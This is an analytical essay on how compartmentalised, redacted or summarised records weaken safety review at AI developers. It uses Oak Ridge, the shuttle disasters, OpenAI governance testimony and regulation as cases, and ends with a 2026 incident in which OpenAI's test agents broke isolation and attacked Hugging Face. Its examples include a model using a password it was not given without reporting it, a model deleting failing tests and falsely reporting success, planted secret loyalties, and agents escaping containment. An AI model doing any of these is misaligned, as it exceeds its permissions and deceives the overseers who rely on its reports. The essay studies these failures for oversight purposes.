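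Most of the people who could investigate the model's training probably have no clearance, so they could read only an unclassified version of the report that the government has approved. That version would have to omit the operation and the contents of the folder, but the model's behaviour may not be secret. "The model used a password it had not been given and did not report it" would give the safety team enough detail to build a mock network and try to reproduce the problem, while "The model exceeded its permissions" would be much less useful. Approval could also take so long that the company trains its next model first.

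If the developer finds the cause, it still has to get the fix onto the network. Anthropic can't patch a deployed Claude model and has to supply a new one, which the military and its cloud providers test without Anthropic's supervision. The company's safety team could show that the new model leaves passwords alone on the mock network, but it would have to rely on the military to find out whether the model also does so on the real one.

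## How missing and redacted records mislead a reviewer

A reviewer inside an AI company may not know that a project record is missing pages, because an incomplete record can look exactly like a complete one. By contrast, a developer that can't monitor its model on a military network knows that it can't. To notice missing pages, the reviewer needs some idea of what the full record would contain.

### What it takes to reconstruct a model's history

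A reviewer needs at least seven kinds of record to trace a model's lineage. The errors in the right-hand column are inferences from how developers train models, not a list of known failures.

| Record | What a reviewer can learn from it | Likely error without it |
|---|---|---|
| Parent checkpoint (the saved weights from which training started) | Which habits the model already had | Blaming the latest training for a behaviour that came from the parent |
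| Training data | What the model has already read, including test questions | Mistaking a memorised answer for ability or good judgement |
| Reward environments (practice tasks and the programs that score them) | Which behaviour earned a reward | Treating cheating as a rare slip when the scoring encouraged it |
| Interventions during training | What staff changed partway through, and why | Assuming a model never had a problem when staff had trained it to stop showing one |
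| Failed evaluations | How many attempts came before the pass | Taking one lucky pass as typical |
| Incidents | What went wrong in testing or use, and whether the repair held | Treating a recurrence as a first occurrence |
| Reasons for past approvals | What had to be true for the approval to make sense | Relying on an old verdict after its conditions have changed |

Records of interventions are probably the easiest to lose, since an engineer can make a change in minutes and mention it only in a chat channel. Suppose a model starts lying about its test results halfway through training. The team adds examples that penalise the lie, and its checks stop detecting it. If the reviewer knew this, they would test for other kinds of lie, in case the training removed only the kind that the checks could detect. Without a record of the change, they would see the clean score and conclude that the model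 had never been inclined to lie.

When failed runs are missing from the record, a pass looks like stronger evidence of safety than it is. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing a test by luck. If the team runs the test five times without improving the model, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. A reviewer who receives only the passing result would put the chance of a lucky pass at 20%.

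The reasons for an approval matter most when a company reuses the approval, as OpenAI ordinarily does for models derived from one below its "High" threshold. If reviewers cleared the parent model partly because it had no internet access, their approval doesn't apply to a new model with a browser, but someone who has the approval without the reasons can't tell.

### Marked removal, unmarked removal, paraphrase and summary

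A custodian who wants to protect part of a record can remove that part or reword it, and the choice affects what a reviewer can work out. A training log might contain this entry: "The model deleted two failing tests and reported that every test had passed. We corrected the scoring program and resumed from Monday's checkpoint."

In a marked removal, the custodian blacks out the first sentence but leaves the bar visible. The reviewer can see that something happened just before the team corrected the scoring program, and can ask what it was. A stated reason, such as "customer data", helps the reviewer decide whether to ask. Marks become less useful as they multiply, because no reviewer can follow up on four hundred of them.

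A note explaining a redaction can also misdescribe what was removed. In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalls that Army censors read his mail while he worked on the atomic bomb, and that he and his wife liked to exchange coded messages. One of her letters arrived with a note saying that the censor had removed a code because it came without a key. When he next visited her, she asked where her things were. The "code" had been a shopping list, which included litharge and glycerine to make cement for mending a box. A custodian who isn't a safety specialist could similarly mislabel material removed from a training log.

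If entries are removed without a marker, the log might begin "We corrected the scoring program and resumed from Monday's checkpoint", which reads like routine maintenance. A careful reviewer might notice a jump in the entry numbers or a reply to a missing message, but most would treat the file as complete. The same thing can happen unintentionally when a search tool hides files the reviewer has no permission to open, or when an export skips a private chat channel.

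Suppose a model deleted tests and gave the user a false report. A custodian might paraphrase the record as "The model took an unintended shortcut, which we corrected." This is true, but it omits the false report and leaves no visible gap to alert a reviewer. The word "shortcut" could describe something harmless, and a later reviewer who searches the logs for deleted tests won't find this case. A better paraphrase could describe the deletion and the false report in full while leaving out how the scoring program worked, which is the part a rival would want.

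A summary reduces an incident record to something like "one minor incident in March, since resolved". Readers know that the summary leaves things out, but they don't know which things, and they can't check whether the incident was minor. The sociologist Diane Vaughan notes in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) that executive summaries convey the main points but selectively conceal other information.

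### An illustration: what a clean record is worth

The effect of these losses can be put in numbers. The numbers here are invented, and only the arithmetic is meant seriously. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a hidden defect. Let *s* be the chance that, if the defect exists, the reviewer would have seen a trace of it in the record. The reviewer reads the record and finds nothing. By Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause in the light of new evidence, the chance that the defect is there anyway is:

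0.1(1 − *s*) / (0.1(1 − *s*) + 0.9)

Among 1,000 such models, 100 would have the defect. With *s* at 0.6, reviewers would see a trace in 60 of those and miss it in 40. The 900 sound models would all have clean records too. So 940 models would look clean, and 40 of them, or 4.3%, would be defective.

With a nearly complete record, where *s* is 0.95, the probability falls to 0.55%. If the custodian withholds most of the telling records and *s* drops to 0.1, the probability is 9.1%, barely below the reviewer's initial 10%. It falls below 1% only when *s* is above about 0.91.

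A reviewer is worst off when they have the poor record and believe it is the good one. Removing material without marking the removal produces this mistake. A reviewer who assumes that *s* is 0.95 when it is really 0.1 will report a risk of about half a percent, when the actual risk is about sixteen times higher.

The proportion of pages withheld is a bad guide to *s*. A custodian could remove nearly every trace of the defect while withholding only 2% of a file. This could easily happen without bad faith, because the log of a serious incident is also likely to contain attack methods, customers' names and weaknesses in the company's defences. A rule that protects those details will tend to remove the entries a safety reviewer most needs.

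The calculation assumes that a sound model never produces anything resembling a trace of the defect. In practice, logs contain many false alarms, and reviewers who get used to dismissing them will dismiss some real traces, which lowers *s*. The calculation also treats *s* and the 10% starting figure as known. Nobody knows either for a new kind of defect, though a developer could estimate *s* by planting known problems in old records and counting how many its reviewers find.

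The formula also leaves out what a reviewer can learn from a visible gap. Suppose 60% of the files on defective models contain marked removals, compared with 20% of the files on sound ones. A marked removal then raises the probability of a defect from 10% to 25%, even if the reviewer doesn't know what was removed. This is a reason to mark removals, but a team that wants a quick approval might prefer to leave them unmarked.

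Extra readers help less than they seem to when they all read the same incomplete file. If two reviewers each have an independent 60% chance of seeing the trace, two readings that find nothing lower the probability of a problem to 1.7%. If both miss the trace because the custodian removed the same page, the probability stays at 4.3% after the first reading, however many more people read the file.

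### An illustration: three facts in three projects

Some hazards are not evident from any single record. For example, one team might know that its model has started saving notes in a shared folder. Another team is training a new model on text that includes that folder, and a third plans to stop monitoring the folder because the monitoring costs too much. Each fact seems unremarkable on its own, but together they mean that one model could influence the training of the next with nobody watching.

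Suppose three projects each hold one fact, and a reviewer has an independent 50% chance of being admitted to each project. The reviewer's chance of seeing all three facts is ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5%. With five such reviewers working separately, the chance that at least one sees all three is 1 − (7/8)^5, or about 49%. If the company instead admits each reviewer to only one project and forbids them to talk about it, the chance is zero no matter how many reviewers it hires.

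The same assumptions show how much depends on the ban on talking.

| Access rule for five reviewers | They can't talk | They can pool what they know |
|---|---|---|
| Each has a one-in-two chance of entering each project | 49% | 91% |
| Each enters one project, chosen at random | 0% | 62% |

In the bottom row, nobody enters a second project, but permission to talk still raises the chance from zero to 62%. However, pooling undoes the protection against leaks that project tents provide.

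Real access decisions are rarely independent. Project leaders tend to trust the same few people, and if all five reviewers have identical access, the 49% chance falls to 12.5%. A manager who already suspected that the projects were connected could do much better than chance by giving one reviewer access to all three, but the review is supposed to find that connection.

A reviewer who sees all three facts may still fail to connect them. If reviewers make the connection only half the time, the 49% drops to 28%. The zero, however, is too low, because an executive who receives reports from every project could make the connection. That would require each of the three people writing summaries to have thought a dull fact about a folder was worth including.

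### Uranium at Oak Ridge

Organisations have run into both problems, and the best-known examples come from outside AI. During the Second World War, the US Army split work on the atomic bomb between several sites. Los Alamos designed the weapon, while Oak Ridge separated uranium-235, the explosive form, from ordinary uranium. According to Feynman, the senior people at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, their workers didn't know even that they were separating uranium, and the Army wanted to keep it that way.

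The physicist Emilio Segrè discovered the danger while investigating an unrelated problem. Oak Ridge kept mismeasuring its uranium-235, and he insisted on going there to find out why. At the plant, he saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution and asked if they would handle the purified material the same way. When they said they would, he asked whether it would explode.

The Army knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and that the plant would never hold that much in purified form. But it didn't know that neutrons, the particles that keep a chain reaction going, become far more effective when water slows them down. According to Feynman, about a hundredth as much material in water could start a reaction strong enough to kill people nearby with radiation. Los Alamos understood slow neutrons and Oak Ridge knew how it handled its solutions, but nobody at either site knew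 both until Segrè's visit.

Feynman then went to inspect the plant and found that it was worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed a large stack of boxes in one room, but not the boxes on the other side of the wall. Neutrons can pass through a wall, so the two stacks had to count as one.

A colonel wanted Feynman to give a plant's staff safety rules without explaining the physics. Feynman answered that the staff couldn't follow the rules unless they understood the physics, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless they were told. The colonel agreed. The staff set up groups to do their own calculations, and engineers began to redesign the plant.

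If this account is right, the Army's policy kept a safety fact from the people who needed it, which is a much more direct example of harm from an information barrier than anything known from an AI developer. Other causes were that the process was new, the plant had produced only tiny amounts of purified material, and the Army's calculation gave it false confidence. The barrier did not lead to an accident, so no inquiry tested the account.

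The story of Feynman's visit to Oak Ridge rests mainly on his own memory, and he enjoyed telling stories. The Department of Energy's official biography, *Richard Feynman*, confirms that he worked on critical mass, the amount of material needed to sustain a chain reaction, but doesn't mention the visit. *How a 26-Year-Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge from Nuclear Disaster*, on the local visitor site Explore Oak Ridge, dates the visit to 1944 and places it at the Y-12 plant, but it may just be retelling Feynman's story.

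Rules given without reasons can fail at AI developers too. A developer might tell a team not to train on transcripts from a restricted project without explaining that the model in them had learned to deceive its testers. The team could obey the rule and still train on summaries of the transcripts. Segrè's visit also shows a weakness in need-to-know. He went to fix a measurement, so a strict custodian would have had no reason to let him see how workers moved the solution.

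The comparison is weaker once reviewers have full access. Scientists at Los Alamos could calculate from theory how far apart to put the boxes, but AI reviewers have no theory as dependable and may read a complete record without knowing which combination of facts is dangerous. Even Feynman had trouble with complete records. When engineers later showed him the blueprints for the new plant, he couldn't tell which symbol meant a valve. He pointed at one and asked what would happen if it got stuck, hoping someone would correct him if it wasn't a valve. The engineers traced the pipes and confirmed that he had found a flaw by luck.

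### Columbia and the cameras nobody could discuss

When the space shuttle Columbia took off in January 2003, a piece of foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Sixteen days later, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven astronauts. While Columbia was still in orbit, engineers had asked for pictures of the wing. The US military had the equipment to take them, but its capabilities were secret.

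The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces three requests for pictures of the shuttle. One reached Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, who asked a Defense Department representative to start planning. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, had the effort stopped, and the military's preparations ended within 90 minutes of starting. Managers said earlier pictures had been poor. But the Board noted that nobody in the mission's operational chain of command had the clearance needed to know what the government's imaging systems could do, so managers were deciding "based on little or no knowledge".

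Classification may not be the whole explanation. The Board also found no evidence that anyone from NASA or its contractors had tried to find out how good the pictures would be or how hard they would be to get. NASA (2011), a case study of the accident, adds that Hale, who was involved in the requests, held a Top Secret clearance and knew how to request military pictures. Both accounts can be true, because Hale may have been outside the chain of command the Board had in mind, or his clearance may not have covered the particular systems.

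The managers had other reasons for refusing. Notes obtained by the Board record Ham saying that even if pictures showed damage, nothing could be done about it. She asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for pictures, and they said no, but she never asked the engineers analysing the strike. Secrecy made the managers' low opinion of the pictures harder to correct, but they also showed little interest in correcting it.

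The procedure was also circular. In Senate testimony published by SpaceRef, a NASA witness said that the agency would have got its pictures if it had called the matter urgent, but had no basis for judging that it was. The engineers wanted the pictures to make that judgement. Rodney Rocha, who helped lead their analysis, had warned in an email that without better images it would be "very difficult to even bound the problem".

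The managers received a summary that left out the most important details, though no secrecy rule caused the omission. The engineers had used a computer model called Crater, which its makers had tested on debris of up to 3 cubic inches, while the foam was about 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times larger. Crater predicted damage deeper than the shuttle's protective tiles. The engineers discounted this because the model had overestimated damage in tests with small objects and did not account for a tougher layer at the bottom of each tile. The Board found that the engineers never fully presented these assumptions and uncertainties to the managers, who heard that there was no danger to the flight.

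Even a complete record of why a risk was accepted is not much use to a reviewer who has a different question in mind. Foam had come off the tank on an earlier flight, and officials had accepted the risk and carried on. During Columbia's mission, Ham looked up their reasoning and wrote that it "was lousy then and still is". She had found the weakness that a reviewer should look for, but the Board thought her attention had already moved to whether the next shuttle could launch on time.

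The Board's chairman, Hal Gehman, told Congress that nobody knows whether pictures would have saved the crew, Tim Furniss reported for FlightGlobal. The case therefore can't show that secrecy caused the deaths, but it is an example of people rejecting a source of evidence without knowing what it would have revealed.

AI developers could easily create the same circular requirement that NASA did. A custodian might open restricted logs only to a reviewer who can show a serious problem, when the reviewer may need those logs to show it. Getting the evidence is otherwise easier for a company, because the logs usually exist already and an executive can open them without outside help. NASA would have had to ask the military to take new pictures of Columbia.

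### Challenger and structural secrecy

NASA lost the shuttle Challenger seventeen years before Columbia, and almost none of the relevant information was secret. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints of its booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study of the 'Normalization of Deviance'*. It was 36°F at liftoff, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

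Vaughan used an archive of more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents to reconstruct the history of decisions about the boosters from 1977 onwards. She uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure makes it hard to know and understand what people in another part of it are doing. Work is divided among specialists, who are often far apart and use technical language that others don't follow. Reports get shorter as they go up the hierarchy. As a result, people lack information that nobody has hidden from them, and Vaughan found that managers accused of concealing the booster problems had followed NASA's rules.

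NASA had a review that was supposed to catch such problems. Before each launch, the teams responsible for different sections of the shuttle presented their risk assessments to people from outside the team, whose job was to challenge them. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, and the reviewers had far too much paper to read, so they relied on briefings. Their questions were tough, but they could challenge only what the teams presented. The booster team had looked into each case of damage, found a local cause and judged the risk acceptable. It had data to support each judgement, so the reviewers came to agree.

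Distance caused more trouble the night before the launch, when thirty-four people at three sites discussed the cold by telephone, with no video. The Thiokol group left the line to talk among themselves and came back recommending a launch. The others didn't know that Thiokol's engineers still objected, and the engineers didn't know that people at the other sites had been expecting the launch to be called off.

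After the Challenger accident, two investigators who weren't engineers compared the temperature and the booster damage for every previous launch and found a clear connection. The engineers had said they didn't have the data to convince NASA, but they did have it. Nobody had put it together in one chart. This is the three-facts problem without any access restrictions. It supports lowering the 49% to account for people who have all the facts and miss the connection.

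Vaughan also considers other causes important. NASA was short of money and had promised frequent flights, so stopping for long tests was costly. Engineers were expected to support their arguments with numbers, so well-founded worries they couldn't quantify carried little weight. Over the years, the booster team had grown used to damage that would have alarmed a newcomer.

Structural secrecy explains the earlier years, when one review after another approved boosters that kept coming back damaged, better than it explains the last night. That night, the main warning did reach the people making the decision. The engineers who knew the seals best had said not to launch, and managers who put safety first would have listened. The objection that the term "structural secrecy" lets the managers off too lightly seems right about that decision. In *NASA Revisited*, Vaughan later compared the two accidents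 and observed that investigators had again traced a technical failure to an organisational one.

Of the three cases, Challenger most resembles an ordinary internal safety review. An AI developer's advisory group also judges work it didn't do, mostly from reports by the people who did it. The case suggests that removing information barriers may help less than expected. Reviewers with access to every transcript from every project could be as overwhelmed as NASA's were, and would go back to relying on briefings.

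A NASA reviewer who suspected the boosters could presumably have asked for the temperature at every launch. But a reviewer deliberately shut out of a restricted project may not be allowed to ask for the equivalent records, or may not know they exist.

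## Who is accountable when no one holds the whole picture

The executive who approves an AI model has usually not read its training logs. An engineer who has read them can't stop the release. The custodian of the logs often leads the project under review, so they have a reason to want it approved. If the model later causes harm, the executive can say nobody warned them, the engineer can say they had no vote, and the custodian can say they followed the access rules.

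Who deserves the blame depends on why the decision-maker didn't know. If nobody told them, the fault lies with whoever had a duty to pass the information on, or with the company if it gave nobody that duty. If someone told them something false, that person is responsible, though a decision-maker who could easily have checked shares some of the blame. A decision-maker who avoided learning is harder to judge. An executive can ask for a conclusion without the reasons, or discourage staff from putting a worry in writing, and later say truthfully that they didn't know. The managers of the shuttle Columbia came close to this when they turned down pictures of the wing without consulting the engineers who wanted them. Information barriers make this kind of avoidance easier, because an executive can decline a read-in and justify it as good security practice.

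### OpenAI's directors and the release of ChatGPT

The best-documented examples come from OpenAI, because Elon Musk, who co-founded the company and helped fund it, took it to trial in 2026. OpenAI's nonprofit board was supposed to oversee the business, and witnesses testified about what Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told the board before it fired him in November 2023. Altman returned within days, and directors who had opposed him stepped down.

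The jury found in May that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits of his complaint, according to Fortune (2026). OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the judge accepted the finding. No court has weighed the sworn testimony, much of which came from people with an interest in the dispute.

OpenAI's founders wanted directors to approve dangerous releases. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) includes an October 2015 email in which Altman proposed a safety board as the "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. The following month he planned bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. Neither arrangement can work unless the directors know a release is coming.

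Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman, said publicly in May 2024 that the board had learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had been released (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) describes a deposition in which she said the same under oath. She wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not being very informed (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*).

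Two other former directors support her. Tasha McCauley agreed under oath that the board dismissed Altman partly because he had not told it about ChatGPT, according to extracts in Heath (2026), *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*. Shivon Zilis testified that the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern. Zilis has children with Musk, and his lawyers represented her, but on this point she agrees with directors who have no such ties.

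"Entire board" can't be literally true, because Altman was on the board. So were Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, who presumably also knew about the launch. The directors who learned of it from Twitter were outsiders, whom the board needed for independent oversight.

OpenAI's defenders have mostly disputed how much the omission mattered. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after Altman's return, replied to Toner in The Economist in 2024 that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. If they are right, staff may have believed there was nothing to report. That makes it less likely that anyone meant to deceive the board, but it also shows the weakness of requiring managers to report important releases, because ChatGPT's own makers misjudged how important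 it would be.

The directors also found out by accident that Altman owned OpenAI's startup fund. Toner testified that another director, Adam D'Angelo, heard questions about the fund at a dinner and emailed the board, and that the replies revealed Altman's ownership. Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* cites a Wall Street Journal report that some directors also felt they knew too little about his other investments to judge who would benefit from OpenAI's deals. OpenAI said that Altman had not led its partnership talks with Reddit, one of those investments. That addresses one deal, but the directors still depended on Altman to disclose his conflicts of interest.

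### The GPT-4 test in India

In 2021, OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before their first release. In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the board had approved it. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises an investigation by The New Yorker, reports that Microsoft ran the test against OpenAI's advice. Microsoft at first denied the test and later confirmed it.

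Rosie Campbell, formerly of OpenAI's AGI readiness team (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence), testified that the test took place before the joint board had evaluated the model. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, she didn't think the model posed a huge risk, but she wanted the company to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful.

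McCauley confirmed under oath that Altman's failure to disclose the test was another of the incidents behind his dismissal. She answered only "Yes", which doesn't establish when Altman learned of the test or why he didn't mention it. Windows Central reports that OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations.

If OpenAI did advise against the test, Microsoft was responsible for skipping the review, and OpenAI failed by not telling its own directors. Directors who rely on a review process need to know when someone has bypassed it, even if the model turns out to be safe and a test that hurt nobody may not seem worth reporting.

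### GPT-4 Turbo and the missing legal advice

The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo is about a false statement. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided that a new model didn't need to go through the joint board. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, found that his account differed from Altman's, and then made sure the model went through the board. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she answered "No" when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth.

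Peters doesn't name the model, but other testimony identifies the dispute as the one about GPT-4 Turbo. McCauley confirmed that the directors had counted it against Altman, adding that they "saw screenshots to that effect". She also confirmed that they had held against him his separate claim that the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4.

The screenshots came from a 52-page memo that Sutskever wrote for the independent directors, in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Lawyers for Musk and OpenAI questioned him about it in October 2025, and the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* shows that he knew little of this episode at first hand. Murati had supplied all the screenshots in that part of the memo. Sutskever hadn't spoken to Kwon, and he didn't know whether the model had gone through the joint board or whether Altman had opposed a review. "In hindsight,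 I realize that I didn't know it," he said.

Musk's lawyer went further at trial, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Piedmont Exedra reports that David Schizer, a paid expert witness for Musk, was asked to assume this was true and said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe. Murati, the main witness against Altman on the legal advice, gave testimony that contradicts this assumption. The evidence better supports the claim that Altman misstated the legal advice and Murati caught it, but it does not settle whether he lied or misunderstood Kwon. Altman testified that he believed he was honest and trustworthy, and he denied fostering a "toxic culture of lying," according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

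The directors created their own information barrier while investigating Altman. Sutskever sent the memo only to the independent directors. He kept it from Altman because he feared that Altman would make their discussions "disappear", and he used a disappearing email because he worried that the memo would leak. This secrecy may have protected those who had complained, but Kwon, who could have confirmed or corrected the part about his advice, had no chance to read the memo. Sutskever later called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. Murati, whose complaints had filled much of the memo, said that the board had not followed a process people could trust.

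### What OpenAI changed

In late 2023, ThePrint reported that OpenAI planned an advisory group that would send its safety reports to both the executives and the board. This was the start of the Safety Advisory Group, which gave directors a source of information other than the chief executive.

The law firm WilmerHale investigated Altman's dismissal for OpenAI. In March 2024, the company announced that the firm had found a breakdown in trust, and that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. That seems to conflict with McCauley's list of incidents, several of which involved safety reviews. The two accounts can both be right if the directors worried less about dangerous products than about whether Altman was telling them the truth about reviews. Zilis complained at the trial that the firm had not told the public what really happened.

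Under arrangements OpenAI announced in 2024, company leaders brief the board's Safety and Security Committee on the safety evaluations of major releases, and the committee receives regular reports on current and future models. It can demand further reports and delay a release until the company addresses its concerns. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general also lets the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, attend the for-profit company's board meetings and see the safety information its directors receive.

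These powers would probably have helped with GPT-4 Turbo, because a committee that asked for the joint board's decision would have found out whether one existed. They might not have helped with ChatGPT, because managers have to recognise a release as "major" before they brief anyone on it, and they thought of ChatGPT as a research project. Whether the powers would have helped with the test in India depended on whether OpenAI reported what its partner was doing. Kolter's access is also limited to what managers give the other directors. To catch a false report, the committee would need to do something like open training logs or interview engineers without going through management, and the published powers don't expressly allow that.

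### Secrecy about internal models and the concentration of power

A duty to brief directors on releases could also miss a model that the company only uses internally. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, warn that a developer could keep its best models to itself and use them to build better ones, speeding up progress without the public or the government noticing. They worry that the models might escape the company's control, and that the company might gain enough power to threaten democratic institutions. They recommend rules on who may use internal models and for what, an internal oversight board, and disclosure of key facts to selected outsiders, including governments.

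Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought take the argument further in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize a country have always needed others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials, and enough of those people can refuse. Advanced AI could replace them. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could help a small group:

- Leaders could staff institutions with AI systems that are openly loyal to them.
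- Someone could secretly train a loyalty into systems that other people come to rely on.
- A few people could have sole access to powerful abilities, such as cyberattack or military planning.

Barriers inside a developer matter most for secret loyalties. Anyone who plants one in a model has to stop colleagues from finding it in the training data or in tests, and a restricted project with a short access list would make that easier. OpenAI's founders were already worried about personal control in 2017, when Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that the structure under discussion could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI".

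One reply is that competition limits the danger. A company would need a large lead over its rivals to dominate them, let alone a country, and employees who change jobs take knowledge with them. This is much less reassuring if AI speeds up research enough for a lead of a few months to grow.

Another reply is that if a developer gives more people access to its strongest model, more people can misuse or steal it. But a company can tell its safety staff what an internal model is doing without letting them all run it, so this objection is stronger against sharing the model than against sharing records of its use.

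Altman's return in 2023 also suggests that a chief executive still depends on other people. McCauley testified that OpenAI's staff sided with Altman and that Microsoft worked to restore him. Sutskever withdrew his support for the firing because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed. The staff had influence because the company couldn't run without them. If AI systems could do their work, a threat to leave would have much less effect, which is the change Davidson and colleagues fear.

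None of this shows that anyone at a developer has planned to seize power, and the argument depends on abilities that AI systems may not acquire soon. But letting several independent people see how a developer uses its AI systems internally would be a precaution that requires fairly little effort. McCauley made a similar point about ordinary company governance when she told the court that leaving such decisions to one chief executive was "very suboptimal" and argued for stronger government regulation.

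### What an executive's signature is worth

When few people can see inside a project, everyone else has to rely on an executive's assurance that it is safe. Suppose a warning must pass through four layers of summary to reach the executive, and each layer independently has an 80% chance of passing it on. The chance that it arrives is 0.8^4, or 41%. The executive could therefore honestly give that assurance without having seen the warning.

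Even then, the signature identifies who made the decision and gives that person a reason to ask questions before signing. But it adds very little evidence about the model, because the signer knows only what the summaries contained. An assurance would be more useful if the signer stated which records they had read, whose summaries they had relied on and which reviewers had disagreed.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 deals with a similar problem in financial reporting. It requires the chief executives of US public companies to certify that, to their knowledge, their financial reports contain no material falsehoods. Because an executive who knew little could truthfully certify this, the Act also makes chief executives responsible for controls that bring important information to them, and requires them to certify that they have checked whether the controls work.

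Directors also have a duty to set up a system that keeps them informed. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, after a deadly outbreak of listeria. According to the complaint, the board had no food-safety committee and no procedure that required managers to report food-safety problems to it, so warnings reached managers but not the board. However, directors only have to make a good-faith effort to create a reporting system, and a fairly poor system may be enough.

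California's SB 53, a 2025 law, prohibits developers of the most capable models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This exception might well cover an executive's statement based on a bad summary, unless the executive had an obvious reason to doubt the summary.

### What the law requires companies to tell their own reviewers

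The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has the most direct rules on reviewers' access. It explains how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act, and companies that sign it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agree to follow it. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for AI developers' staff from the testing organisation METR, summarise what evaluators should receive where a risk assessment calls for it:

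- access to the model, which may include its internal activity, its chain of thought and a version with few safeguards
- documentation, which may include training data and earlier results
- enough time before release, with at least 20 business days recommended
- enough computing power, staff and engineering help.

The European Commission's power to enforce these standards began in August 2026. The standards would give a reviewer a good argument for seeing a model's earlier test results, but not a right to see the whole project record. The wording "may include" allows a company to decide that a particular assessment doesn't need the training data. The deepest access to the model also has to be compatible with security, which gives a cautious custodian a reason to refuse it.

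The Code also requires companies to keep the people who manage risk independent, give them adequate resources, including access to information, and let staff challenge decisions about risk. These requirements could help a safety researcher who needs records from a restricted project, but the Code doesn't specify who decides if the researcher and the custodian of the records disagree.

SB 53 relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that promises in its framework to show reviewers certain records therefore has a legal reason to do so, but Kodama and Chen describe no general right for internal reviewers to see such records. The law does require a process for risk staff to report serious dangers anonymously and for company leaders to hear about them. Large developers must also send California's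 Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This partly addresses the worry about models that never leave the company, although the state, like the company's executives, receives only a summary.

Incident reporting may do more to move information across internal barriers. Under the Code, a company that reports a serious incident must describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause, which requires access to the relevant logs. It must also keep the documentation for at least five years. SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report most critical incidents. If a restricted team notices that a model has deceived its developers but doesn't recognise this as a reportable incident, the company's compliance staff may not learn of it until much later. Kodama and Chen don't explain whose knowledge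 counts as the company's discovery, so a developer with strict barriers would be wise to make that team responsible for alerting compliance staff.

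## What investigators could see after the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face led to the fullest public account of outsiders reconstructing an AI system's behaviour from a developer's restricted records. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It ran tens of thousands of copies as agents and meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack that reached Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI connected it with its agents.

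OpenAI then invited three outsiders to examine how the agents had behaved: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes what they found and what they couldn't see.

### The terms of the inquiry

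The three reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and spent six days on its premises over three visits. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing for free. They could ask for data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They spoke in some depth with nine of the company's researchers.

OpenAI limited the team's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It said a model first gained administrator access to an internal software service on 26 June, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The agreement listed seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. It excluded earlier incidents in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. The team also couldn't examine how training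 had produced the behaviour or whether it belonged to a wider pattern.

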